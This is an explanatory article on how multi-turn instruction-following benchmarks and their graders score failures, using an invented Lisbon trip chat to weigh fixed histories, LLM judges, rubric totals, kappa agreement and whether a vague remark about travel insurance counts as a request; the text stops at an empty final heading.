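# How evaluators grade instruction-following failures in multi-turn chat, including ignored vague requests for later

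## How a chat reply is tested and scored

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, uses a large language model to answer typed messages. Developers test their assistants before and after release, and universities and independent firms test them too. Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks contain questions in mathematics or medicine. Others test instruction following, which means whether the assistant does what it is told. Some of these now test whole conversations, because an instruction can come at any point and may apply to many later messages or take effect only after many messages.

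A turn is one message from the user or the assistant, though researchers who write of a "50-turn conversation" usually count only the user's messages. The conversation history is all the messages before the one that now needs an answer. Each time the user writes, the software gives the model that history again along with the new message, and the model uses both to produce the next reply. A system prompt may come before the first message. It is text from the operator, the company that offers the assistant in its own product, that sets out how the assistant should behave. Users normally do not see it.

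### The Lisbon conversation

In a constructed example, a user planning a week in Lisbon writes, "I should probably sort out travel insurance at some point too. Anyway, what should we do on Sunday?" Three turns later the user writes, "I think that's everything, thanks!" Here are six invented replies, four to the Sunday message and two to the closing one.

| Reply | Answers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
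| A | the Sunday message | Suggests things to do on Sunday and stops there |
| B | the Sunday message | Does the same, and says insurance can be looked at whenever the user likes |
| C | the Sunday message | Does the same, and adds 600 words on travel insurance |
| D | the Sunday message | Does the same, and promises a reminder about the insurance tomorrow |
| E | the closing message | Says goodbye |
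| F | the closing message | Mentions the insurance |

The first four replies all leave the user with a plan for Sunday. They differ only in how they handle a remark that had no deadline and was not phrased as a request. To score that difference, an evaluator has to decide which replies to score, and then who or what will score them.

### One scored reply, or all of them

In the usual test the benchmark's builders fix the whole history in advance, the assistant's messages included. The model under test receives this history and one final user message, and it writes one reply. Only that reply gets a score. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, set the arrangement out formally. A task is a sequence

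x = (s, u₁, a₁, …, uₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, uₙ)

where s is an optional system prompt, each u is a user message and each a is an assistant message from the fixed history. The model writes a final reply r. Each of the k instructions in the conversation has a check, vⱼ(x, r), which equals 1 if the reply satisfies the instruction and 0 if it does not. The task's result is the product v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ, so a single 0 fails the whole task. The Lisbon conversation would make two such tasks, one that ends with the Sunday message and one that ends with the thanks.

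In *Audio MultiChallenge*, a test of spoken dialogue, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) call writing the assistant's side in advance the fixed-context protocol, and say they use it to avoid conversation drift. If the model writes its own earlier replies while the user's messages stay on script, those messages may stop making sense. Suppose the model produces reply C on the Sunday turn. The user now has 600 words on insurance and may well regard the matter as closed by the time they write "I think that's everything, thanks!" A plain goodbye would then leave nothing out, but it would lose marks on a scoring question written for a history containing reply A.

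A fixed history removes that problem, but someone has to choose which reply to the Sunday message goes into the history of the closing task. The model under test wrote none of these replies, yet the choice changes what counts as a good goodbye. With reply A, nobody has addressed the remark about insurance yet. With B, the assistant has already addressed it once. With D, the assistant has promised a reminder, and a careful last reply might have to take that promise back.

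Some benchmarks, such as *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), sit in between. *DistressBench* tests how assistants respond to simulated users who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers fix the user's messages, let the model write every reply, and grade only the last one. To limit drift, they first check that the scripted messages stay plausible after new replies. They argue that a criterion met only in an earlier turn does not help the user who reads the final reply. They also tried giving credit for a criterion met in any of the model's replies, which marked a further 13.5% of criteria as met. In the Lisbon case, a model that writes B and then E fails under the final-reply rule because its goodbye doesn't mention insurance, but passes under the any-turn rule because its reply on the Sunday turn does. The argument for grading only the last reply is strong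 when the missing content is a crisis line, which the person needs to see at that moment. It is weaker for travel insurance, where one good sentence on the Sunday turn may have been all the user wanted.

Scoring every turn gives more information than scoring only the final reply, but it takes more work. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 conversations with 50 user messages each, and a language model checks every reply against each instruction then in force. With just one instruction, stated at the start and meant to last, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the fiftieth. To measure such a decline from final replies alone, evaluators have to write conversation histories of different lengths. Xu and colleagues did this and found no decline between four and ten user messages. The two results are compatible because SEQUOR's conversations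 are much longer.

Scoring every turn does not solve the problem of the scripted user. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examines the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark in which the model has to call software tools. A program compares the model's calls with a reference list on each turn, and the model must pass every turn. In some of the 800 scripted dialogues, the user leaves out a necessary value and supplies it in the next message, whether or not the model asked for it. The scripted user never responds to the model's question, and the model gets no credit for asking. An assistant that asked the Lisbon user "Shall we look at insurance now, or after the itinerary?" would also get no answer under such a script.

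If a test needs a user who responds to the model's replies, a second language model has to play that user. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says tests of conversational agents often need this. Each tested model then faces a slightly different conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) measures the effect of conversation itself by comparing a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to a matching single message. If the conversational reply wins less than half of these comparisons, the model handles the task worse in a conversation than in a single message.

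### Programs, people and LLM judges

The grader is the program, person, or LLM judge that scores the reply. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another model's output.

Multi-turn testing in its current form dates to 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues) introduced 80 two-turn questions and used GPT-4 to score each reply out of ten. A few months later, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) instead used only instructions that a program can check, covering 25 kinds in 541 single-message prompts. The survey page *Multi-Turn Instruction Following* traces nearly all later multi-turn tests to MT-Bench, which they extend with longer conversations, finer lists of abilities or more languages. From 2025, scoring became specific to each conversation. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh,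 Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gave each conversation its own yes/no question, and the spoken version that followed gave each one several.

Programs are inexpensive to run and return the same result every time. They suit an instruction such as "write in more than 400 words", but they can fail a correct reply over a small difference in form. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to end an email with a set phrase. A reply that puts the phrase in bold fails a simple text match because of the formatting marks. They therefore report a second, looser score, which repeats the check after removing the formatting, the first line or the last line. The looser score misses some real violations, so they report it alongside the strict score. They saw no clear standard that a program could check for an instruction like "write with a funny tone".

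A program that searches the Lisbon replies for the word "insurance" correctly separates F from E. On the Sunday message, it fails A and passes B, C and D, even though one of those is far too long and another makes a promise the assistant may be unable to keep. It would also fail a reply that said "remember to get cover before you fly".

A person can easily tell B from C, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 graders, mostly graduate students, who compared pairs of answers. Excluding ties, two people picked the same winner on the first turn 81% of the time, while GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time. That result did much to gain acceptance for LLM judges.

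An LLM judge can detect only the failures that show in the text of its prompt. *SKG-Eval* (2026) prints two prompts for the same judge. One contains the latest user message and the reply, and asks for a score from 1 to 5. The other contains the whole conversation. A judge scoring Reply E with the shorter prompt is given only "I think that's everything, thanks!" and a polite goodbye, so it has no reason to take off a point. The insurance remark is in the earlier messages, which that prompt leaves out.

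Judges can also favor a reply because it is longer. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained lists with reworded copies of the same lists, then asked three AI judges whether the padded answers were better. Two of the judges preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but a judge with the same weakness would put reply C ahead of reply B.

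### Rubric items and how they add up

A grader asked for a mark out of ten has to decide what matters. A rubric item removes that decision by giving the grader one written criterion, usually a yes/no question, to apply to the reply. For the closing message in Lisbon, an item could be "Does the reply mention travel insurance?" F would get a yes and E a no. The Sunday message would need more than one item, because B, C and D would all get the same answer to that question.

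An item has to be answerable from the reply under test. Xu and colleagues removed 462 items from their own benchmark because they asked about an earlier turn, or about every turn at once, and only the final reply is scored. They would also have removed "Did the assistant pick up the insurance remark when the user made it?"

When a conversation has several items to check, evaluators can report an item pass rate, which is the share of individual items that replies meet, or a task pass rate, which is the share of conversations in which the reply meets every item. The task pass rate is always stricter. In the test by Gosai and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, met 82.5% of the items in an average conversation but passed only 54.7% of the conversations. Rein and colleagues instead have clinicians give each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, and the score is the share of the total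 weight that the reply earns. Their leading model scored 88.4% and met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, while the median model scored 71.4% and met every criterion in 2.3%.

The choice of total strongly affects how much a reply loses for ignoring a passing remark. If a rubric for the Sunday message has nine items about the day's plan and one about the insurance, and Reply A misses only the insurance item, it scores 90% by items. By task it scores zero, the same as a reply that sent the user to the wrong city.

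### Agreement between graders

Whatever the total, it is worth no more than the verdicts under it, and the common check on verdicts is to have two graders score the same items and compare. Raw agreement flatters them when most items pass. Two graders who said yes to everything would agree perfectly and would have told nobody anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

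Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if their verdicts were unrelated but each kept its own rate of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative when agreement is worse than chance.

Suppose two judges each pass 93% of items and give the same verdict on 95%. The probability that both would pass an item by chance is 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865, and the probability that both would fail it is 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.005. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.87, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.62. If each judge had passed half the items, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

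The two judges agree on most items, but they agree less often about failures. Out of 1,000 items, both pass 905, both fail 45, and they split on 50. Each judge fails 70 items, and the other agrees on only 45 of those, which is less than two-thirds. This lower agreement applies to ignored remarks, because judges rarely fail a reply for ignoring one.

These figures are close to real ones. Xu and colleagues had three LLM judges score the same replies from 14 models. On the items that needed a judge, pairs of judges agreed 92.7% to 94.5% of the time, with kappa between 0.53 and 0.64. It isn't settled whether that is good enough. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, but the cut-offs are based on opinion.

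Kappa also matters when choosing whether to score one reply or all of them. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label their crisis conversations turn by turn as well as at the end. The clinicians reached a kappa of 0.64 on the final reply but only about 0.03 on the separate turns of the same conversations (by Fleiss's kappa, which is related to Cohen's but handles more than two graders). That is almost no agreement beyond chance, and the team withdrew its turn-by-turn measure. Canaverde and colleagues could score all fifty turns partly because they had already removed subjective instructions, keeping only those on which several LLM judges usually gave the same verdict. That filter would probably remove a vague request such as "I should probably sort out travel insurance at some point too."

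## What counts as a failure over several turns

Two graders can read Reply A, which plans the Sunday and leaves out the insurance, and disagree only because they mean different things by "failure". A reply fails an instruction when four conditions all hold:

1. The user or the operator made a request.
2. The request bears on this reply, because it is in force or has fallen due.
3. The reply does not meet the request, by a standard the grader can state.
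4. Nothing excuses the miss.

If one condition is missing, the reply may still be dull or wrong, but it has not failed to follow an instruction.

### Testing the conditions

In one conversation from MultiChallenge, the benchmark by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, a user organizing a children's film festival tells the assistant never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. This is a standing instruction, meaning it applies to every later reply. If the user had asked only for good films from the 1990s, recommending a thriller rated 15 would not have broken any instruction.

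An instruction can be in force and still have no bearing on a reply. When the festival user asks how many chairs fit in a hall, no answer can break the rule about age ratings. To screen out instructions that apply to too few tasks, Canaverde and colleagues paired each instruction they collected from real chats with 100 tasks and kept it only if every LLM judge found it applicable to at least 70% of the tasks. They left out instructions like "Your answer must include a Python function definition", which makes sense only for programming tasks.

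A deferred request asks for something later, so a reply can fail it only once it is due. Suppose the festival user writes, "Once we've settled the program, draft the invitation." A reply without an invitation is correct while the user is still choosing films, but it is a failure after the user writes, "That's the program settled."

The third condition causes more trouble because some graders are stricter than others. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the user wants a poem where the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 got two of the three links right, but the checking program failed the reply because one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light". Sirdeshmukh and colleagues were more lenient when they searched for test conversations. They told the AI system doing the search to give models the benefit of the doubt, and not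 to count a reply as a failure if the model had understood the request but missed a minor part. The poem would probably pass by that standard.

Yet the same system also received an example in which a few words are enough to fail. The user has asked for no opinions, and the assistant eventually calls the conversation "thought-provoking and interesting". The two standards are hard to reconcile, so a grader has to pick one before reading the replies. For the Lisbon remark, the grader must decide in advance whether "don't forget your paperwork" counts as mentioning insurance.

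### Four excuses

**The user changed the instruction.** In some of Canaverde and colleagues' conversations, a new instruction replaces the old one every five or ten turns, and the judge checks only the current one. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents EvolIF, a benchmark in which a program adds, alters and removes instructions as the conversation goes on. EvolIF sorts the instructions into 12 groups whose members contradict one another and never lets a topic have two from the same group, so the grader always knows which instruction is current.

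Real users don't always make clear whether an earlier instruction still applies. If the festival user adds a late screening for adults, the ratings rule no longer covers that screening but still covers the others. In the Lisbon chat, "Our bank card covers us, actually" would entirely withdraw the user's remark about insurance. "I think that's everything, thanks!" is more ambiguous, since the user may have dropped the idea of insurance or may have forgotten it.

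**A higher-priority instruction overrides it.** Operators can limit what an assistant does for users. In another case from Xu and colleagues, the system prompt sets up a social media adviser whose knowledge of trends ends in early 2023, and tells it to admit this when asked about later events. The user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. A reply that admits the limit and gives general advice doesn't provide the list, but the operator's instruction excuses the omission. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke that instruction by presenting its advice as the latest for June 2024, even though its reply looks more helpful. IHEval, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues cite, tests whether models follow system instructions over conflicting user instructions.

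Some instructions contradict each other, so no reply can follow them all. For example, a reply cannot give only one option from a list, with no explanation, and also meet a minimum word count. Xu and colleagues marked six such instructions by hand and never combined them with others. They then had a strong model attempt each finished task up to eight times, and kept the task only if at least one reply met every instruction.

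That filter separates impossible instructions from difficult ones. One instruction that passed it asks for a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models they tested never managed it in 369 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro managed it in 4 of 31. A miss on this instruction counts as a failure, even though most models miss. An assistant with no means of sending a message tomorrow is excused for not delivering a reminder, because no amount of skill would let it do so. It isn't excused for staying silent, because it can still tell the user that it can't send one.

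**The assistant has to ask a clarifying question first.** If the Lisbon user has discussed two tours and writes "book that one", an assistant that asks which tour they mean has not ignored the request. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) judged the user's latest message unclear in 22 of 100 randomly chosen exchanges between Amazon Alexa customers and the chatbot Chirpy Cardinal. Speech recognition and background noise caused much of this, so unclear messages should be less common in typed chat.

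A clarifying question excuses a delay only if the assistant needs the answer, and only until the user gives it. Once the user has named the tour, the assistant should book it. An assistant can acknowledge "I should probably sort out travel insurance at some point too" without clarification, so the excuse doesn't apply to Reply A.

### MultiChallenge's four categories

Most benchmarks sort failures by what the model needed to do with the earlier conversation, rather than stating these conditions one by one. MultiChallenge, for example, has 273 conversations in four categories, with an average of five turns and a maximum of 10.

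| Category | Conversations | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | The festival user later asks for historical films, and the assistant suggests one rated 15 |
| Inference memory | 113 | A user choosing a restaurant mentions his girlfriend's nut allergy, later asks for dessert recipes, and gets one with nuts |
| Reliable versioned editing | 41 | A user revises a schedule several times, then asks for a change to an earlier version, and the assistant edits the wrong one |
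| Self-coherence | 50 | The assistant says to register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi, then agrees with a user who says that only choosing a book remains |

The categories cover different kinds of obligation. In instruction retention, the user explicitly says in the first message that the instruction holds for the whole conversation, and never contradicts it later. This meets the first two conditions and rules out one excuse for failing. Self-coherence only requires the assistant to stand by what it said earlier when the user suggests otherwise, and doesn't depend on any user instruction.

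Inference memory is the category closest to the insurance remark. The user mentions the allergy in passing ("Btw she has nut allergies") and never asks the assistant to remember it, but the last message asks for recipes, which the assistant can't suggest safely without considering the allergy. Every MultiChallenge conversation ends with a question or requirement of this sort. The Lisbon conversation ends with thanks, which an assistant can answer without knowing anything about insurance. Reply E therefore falls outside all four categories, though it would have been an ordinary memory failure if the user had asked, "What's left to do before we fly?"

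Reminders, a kind of request for later, are among the topics that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues used to generate conversations. In one printed plan, a travel blogger asks for a reminder to write about a restaurant on 10 November, then later changes the reminder without repeating its details. Because the user brings up the reminder again, the assistant only has to remember what it was about. Nobody tests whether the assistant would have raised it unprompted.

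In January 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an average pass rate of 41.4% across the four categories. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 37.2% and GPT-4o 12.5%. These figures are a poor guide to how often assistants failed in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models had failed. This selected for conversations that were hard for those six models in particular.

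Scores then rose quickly. In March 2026, *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) put Gemini 3 Pro first with 65.67%, just ahead of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. Gupta and Siegel had also changed the judge and revised 54 of the tasks, partly to remove cases where several replies could reasonably pass, so some of the rise from 41.4% may come from the test rather than the models. Scores on the leaderboard of Sirdeshmukh and colleagues later passed 66%, which Gupta and Siegel had raised as a possible soft ceiling for current methods. Muse Spark reached 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2%, and the margins of error overlap enough for all three to share first place.

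The gains were uneven. In the March results, Gemini 3 Pro passed 82.0% of the inference memory conversations, while no model passed more than 57.5% of those on versioned editing. Noticing a detail the user mentioned in passing has become one of the easier parts of the benchmark, at least when the final question depends on it.

### Ignoring as an error of its own

Researchers who studied chatbots before ChatGPT called what Reply A does "ignoring." They gave it a separate label because their systems often produced replies unrelated to what the user had written.

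*Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) lists 17 types of error. In five of them, the system ignores a user's question, request, proposal, greeting or expectation. Ignoring an expectation means giving a reply that has the right form but lacks the content the user wanted, as when a user asks whether the system has favorite sweets and it answers only "Yes". In the example of an ignored request, a user says "Please buy it next time" and the system answers with a remark about a costume suited to hot weather. Although the request is for later, the reply is already an error because it doesn't acknowledge the request, regardless of whether the system buys anything next time.

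The distinction between a request and an expectation is useful in the Lisbon case. Judged by form alone, Reply A ignores nothing, because the user asked one question, about Sunday, and got an answer. A grader who wants to fail it has to argue that the user also expected some response to the insurance remark. The taxonomy allows that kind of argument, but its definition covers replies that answer in the right form and miss the intention behind the message. A grader who applies it to a second remark in the same message has to defend that choice.

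Two expert annotators who applied the taxonomy reached a kappa of 0.567, and ten crowd workers reached 0.488. Agreement was lower with two earlier taxonomies, between 0.186 and 0.427 on the same replies. But the annotators saw only replies that at least half of 30 earlier readers had found inappropriate or possibly inappropriate. The kappa therefore measures agreement about which error a bad reply contains, not about whether a reply is bad, which is the difficult question about Reply A.

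*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) presents ABC-Eval, a method in which people read a whole conversation and mark each chatbot message yes or no on 16 behaviors. One is "Ignore", for a response that ignores what the user just said. Finch, Finch and Choi took many of the labels from Higashinaka and colleagues and refined the definitions to raise agreement between annotators. Annotators first practiced on three conversations with known answers, and only those who made mistakes on fewer than three turns of the last one could do the task that includes "Ignore". A chatbot's score for a behavior is the share of its messages that show it.

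In the Chirpy Cardinal study, See and Manning counted a reply as ignoring the user if it failed to acknowledge the latest message, left a question unanswered, did not respond adequately to a request, or jumped to an unrelated topic. That applied to 20% of their 100 exchanges, but to only 14.5% of the 69 in which the user was clear and had not already complained. Counting exchanges in which the user was unclear or had already complained therefore makes the chatbot look worse than it was. The replies came from a version of GPT-2, which was tiny by present standards, so the rates are only of historical interest.

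Another finding from the same paper has held up better: users complained immediately about only 8 of the 53 replies that contained an error. Some users instead patiently explained facts about the world to the chatbot. A developer who looks for ignored requests by searching chat logs for annoyed users would miss most of them. A user who half-remembers mentioning insurance is even less likely to object.

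Under all three sets of definitions, a grader compares a reply only with the message just before it. Under ABC-Eval, Reply A could count as ignoring because the user "just said" the part about insurance, but Reply E could not, because the user had just said thanks and the assistant answered politely. Higashinaka and colleagues also count returning to an earlier topic without a reason as an error. A grader using their taxonomy might therefore mark down Reply F for mentioning the insurance, unless the user's earlier remark counts as reason enough.

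### Whether the model has forgotten

Within about ten turns, the evidence is mostly against the idea that longer conversations produce more failures. Calling these failures "forgetting" can therefore be misleading, because the word suggests that an instruction fades as messages accumulate.

Xu and colleagues designed ComplexIF to separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the number of instructions. One part has 1,245 tasks with one to three strict formatting rules, such as placing a keyword at a set position, spread over four to ten user messages. A program checks the final reply. Across 14 models, the average task pass rate fell from 33.4% with one instruction to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Conversation length made no difference, and models followed instructions from the opening message as often as those given just before the end.

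Adding instructions to a task did not make each one harder to follow. Models met between 33.4% and 40.1% of them regardless of how many the task had. The task pass rate falls because each additional instruction is another chance to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40.7% of the tasks with one instruction. If its chances of meeting each of three instructions were independent, it would pass 0.407³, or about 7%, of the tasks with three, but it passed 15.3%. All 14 models did better than this kind of prediction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making every instruction in them hard to follow, so failures cluster in those tasks.

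The other part of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks with criteria such as tone, audience and scope, and is closer to what people ask of a travel planner. Models met about nine in ten of these criteria, but the task pass rate dropped from 75.7% for tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20.

The "Sea-light" poem is consistent with this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly hadn't forgotten the rule, since it followed it twice and nearly a third time. Reasoning before answering also raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%. This would be expected if models have difficulty planning a reply around several demands, although rereading the instructions while reasoning could also help a forgetful model. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also saw no visible trend with the number of turns, in conversations of similar length.

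Xu and colleagues point out a gap in the ComplexIF test. The first instruction always comes in the opening message, so its age equals the length of the conversation, and the data cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

The 26% fall that SEQUOR recorded was for a single instruction. Over 50 turns, average accuracy fell by 38% when Canaverde and colleagues gave three instructions together at the start, and by 63% when up to three arrived one after another. The number of instructions cannot explain that difference, because from turn 11 the models in the faster version of the one-by-one test had the same three instructions to follow as the models that got them all at the start, and they still did worse.

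When a new instruction replaced the old one, accuracy jumped back to its starting level, then fell again, often faster than before. So models can still follow an instruction late in a conversation if the user has just given it.

Some of the decline might have occurred because Canaverde and colleagues cut off the oldest part of any conversation that was too long for the model, and that part could include the instruction itself. But average accuracy still fell by 27% in a mixed test where every active instruction was at most 15 turns old. The accuracy of the strongest model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell far less in the easier tests, by at most 12%, but it fell by 40% when instructions accumulated one by one.

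The two benchmarks also differ in who writes the history, which may matter as much as length. A strong model wrote the fixed history in ComplexIF. In SEQUOR each model writes its own replies, so a lapse at turn 12 stays in the history for the next 38 turns, where the model may copy it. The results from EvolIF point the same way. Jia and colleagues let a conversation run until the model has failed three turns in a row. GPT-5, the best of ten models, lasted 19.3 turns on average and got 14.1 of them completely right, a success rate of 73%. If its failures had fallen at random at that rate, three in a row would have taken about 68 turns to occur, much longer than 19.3, so one failure tends to lead to another.

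EvolIF cannot show why models fail in later turns, because its instructions change and accumulate as the conversation goes on. Later turns are therefore usually harder. Jia and colleagues report that conversations ended most often around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, which they interpret as a limit on the complexity models can handle. The earlier cluster is partly due to the test's rules, since no conversation can end before its third turn.

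*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) describes a small experiment with a single instruction to answer in at most five sentences. When that instruction came in the same message as a question that tempted the model to write more, GPT-4o kept to the limit 96% of the time. When unrelated chat came between them, that fell to 63%. The smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 93% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 96% to 89%. Among the longer conversations, compliance did not fall steadily as turns were added. Much of the drop seems to come from putting other topics between an instruction and the moment it matters, rather than from the number of instructions or the length of the conversation. The Lisbon user does this by moving on to Sunday in the very next sentence.

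These experiments all used explicit instructions, mostly about form, rather than vague remarks about later, so they measure a model's ability to keep a rule more than its ability to recognize one. A model can have the words "travel insurance" available and still treat them as small talk. Testers could check whether the model in Reply E lost the remark or only failed to act on it by asking next, "Did I mention anything else I needed to do?" If the model then names the insurance, it had not lost the remark. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues keep such direct questions out of their memory tests because they want to measure whether a model recognizes a relevant detail without prompting. Reply E gets the same mark either way, but a developer would need to know which failure occurred before trying to fix it.

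## When a vague remark is a request

Before failing Reply A for ignoring "I should probably sort out travel insurance at some point too," a grader has to decide whether the user asked for anything. The remark contains no question or command, and it doesn't mention the assistant.

### How a statement can ask for something

An indirect speech act does one thing by way of another, such as making a request by asking a question. The philosopher John Searle set out the standard account in 1975. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but a dinner guest who answers "Yes" and doesn't pass the salt has missed the request. On Searle's account, the guest can infer the request from what both people already know. The speaker can see that the guest is able to reach the salt, so has no reason to ask about it. The guest also has to be able to pass the salt in order to do so, and asking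 about that ability suggests that the speaker wants it passed. People also make indirect requests by stating a wish or giving a reason to do something.

Paul Grice's account covers hints of every kind. He held that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as the other person needs. When a remark seems to fall short, the hearer looks for an unstated meaning, which Grice called an implicature, that would make sense of it. In an example from *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), Peter offers Mary coffee, and she answers that she doesn't want energizing drinks at that time of day. Although she hasn't mentioned coffee, Peter assumes her answer is relevant, adds the premise that coffee is energizing, and concludes that she is turning it down.

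The same reasoning is less certain when applied to the Lisbon user's remark. Peter had asked a question, so Mary's remark had to be an answer to it, but nobody had asked the Lisbon user about insurance. The remark is relevant if the user wants help with insurance, but also if they are just listing their own chores as they type.

Indirect requests are common. Trott, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Prosody in Disambiguating English Indirect Requests*, cite studies of everyday American English in which 46% to 79% of requests were indirect. But many of these have a stock form, and people are much more likely to read a sentence as a request when it has one. The researchers showed 78 people a series of sentences and asked whether each one was a request. The answer was yes 91% of the time for questions such as "Can you open that window?", but only 16% of the time for statements such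 as "My office is really hot" and "My soup is cold".

These readers saw each sentence without context, and a waiter would presumably take "My soup is cold" differently. When speakers recorded each sentence both as a request and as a plain question or statement, listeners identified the intended meaning from tone of voice 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing. A grader reading typed chat can't hear tone and has to rely on the rest of the conversation.

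### Implicit, vague, ambiguous and underspecified

People call a message "vague" for four reasons, and only one of them affects whether the user asked for anything. Each of these invented messages from the Lisbon user is vague in only one of these ways.

| Property | Message | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit: not in the form of a request | "It'd be useful to know which museums close on Mondays." | The user clearly wants a list, but the sentence is a statement |
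| Vague: no clear standard for satisfying it | "Make Sunday a bit more relaxed." | This is a command, but nothing settles how relaxed is relaxed enough |
| Ambiguous: several distinct readings | "How do we get to the bridge?" | Lisbon has two famous bridges |
| Underspecified: necessary facts are missing | "What will the train to Sintra cost us altogether?" | The question is clear, but the assistant doesn't know how many people are going |

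Researchers don't always separate ambiguous questions from questions that lack information. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations about collections of documents, counts a question as underspecified if it is ill-formed, ambiguous or short of information. A low score on those questions therefore doesn't show which of these problems the model handled badly. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes ambiguity and defines a question as underspecified if the known facts leave more than one possible answer. The question's degree, k, is the smallest number of missing facts that would always settle the answer. If the Sintra fare depends only on how many adults and how many children are going, k is 2.

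The term "implicit" can also describe requirements that users expect an AI agent to meet but never state. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether agents meet them. For example, a user at a medical appointment who says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" may still want calls from emergency contacts to get through. That request is explicit and only one of its conditions is implicit, whereas in the insurance remark it is unclear whether the user is asking for anything.

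The insurance remark has all four properties. It is implicit because the user is describing their own plans. It is vague because "at some point" sets no time and "sort out" sets no standard. It is ambiguous because sorting out insurance could mean buying a policy or checking whether a bank card already provides one. It is underspecified because nobody could recommend a policy without knowing the travelers' ages and where they live. Only the implicitness makes it doubtful that the user asked for anything. The other three properties affect how and when an assistant could carry out the request, so a grader shouldn't excuse Reply A just because the remark was vague. "Make Sunday a bit more relaxed" is vague too, and a reply that left Sunday unchanged would plainly fail.

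### Request or thinking aloud

One reason to read the remark as a request is that the user made it to a travel planner. People don't usually tell a travel planner about their chores for no reason, and a user who only wanted to make a private note didn't need to type it into the chat. Insurance is also part of preparing for a trip, and the word "too" adds it to the things the user and the planner are already arranging.

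The case for reading the remark as thinking aloud rests on its wording. The user says what they "should probably" do and doesn't mention the assistant. This is even further from a request than "My soup is cold", which at least describes a problem the listener could fix. The user then changes the subject with "Anyway" and asks a direct question about Sunday, so they could have asked directly about insurance too.

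A short mention of insurance takes little time to read, and traveling without insurance could be expensive. That is a good reason for an assistant to mention it, but it isn't evidence that the user asked, because the same reason would apply if the user had never brought up insurance.

From these two sentences alone, we can read the remark as at most a request that the assistant take note of insurance, not that it explain or buy it. The difference matters because the request sets the standard for the reply. Reply B, which says that insurance can be looked at whenever the user likes, would satisfy the smaller request but not the larger one. Reply C is a 600-word answer to a request that the user probably didn't make.

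### Evidence that tips the balance

What a speaker knows can change how people interpret a remark. Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, gave readers short stories that ended with a remark such as "It's cold in here". Each story contained an obstacle, such as a broken heater. The reader always knew about the obstacle, but the character who made the remark sometimes didn't. Readers then chose between two paraphrases of the remark, one a request and the other a complaint or other plain statement. A character who knows that the heater is broken is probably not asking anyone to turn it on, and readers' choices depended significantly on what the character could have known.

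Whether a vague remark in a chat is a request depends on the earlier conversation. Suppose a user planning a trip mentions insurance. If the assistant has already said that it can't help with insurance, the user knows this and is probably thinking aloud. The same is true if the user has written "My partner deals with the paperwork". But if the user opened the conversation with "Help me get everything sorted before we fly", insurance is part of the assistant's job. The user's past behavior also matters. If they wrote earlier, "We'll have to get in from the airport somehow", and thanked the assistant for looking up the metro, they make requests by mentioning chores, and the insurance remark is probably a request too.

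The grader should use only evidence that the assistant had when it wrote the reply. If the user asks two turns later, "So what about that insurance?", a grader reading the whole conversation knows that the user wanted help, but the assistant didn't know that when it answered the Sunday message. The later message can count against a reply that comes after it, but not against Reply A.

### How often readers disagree

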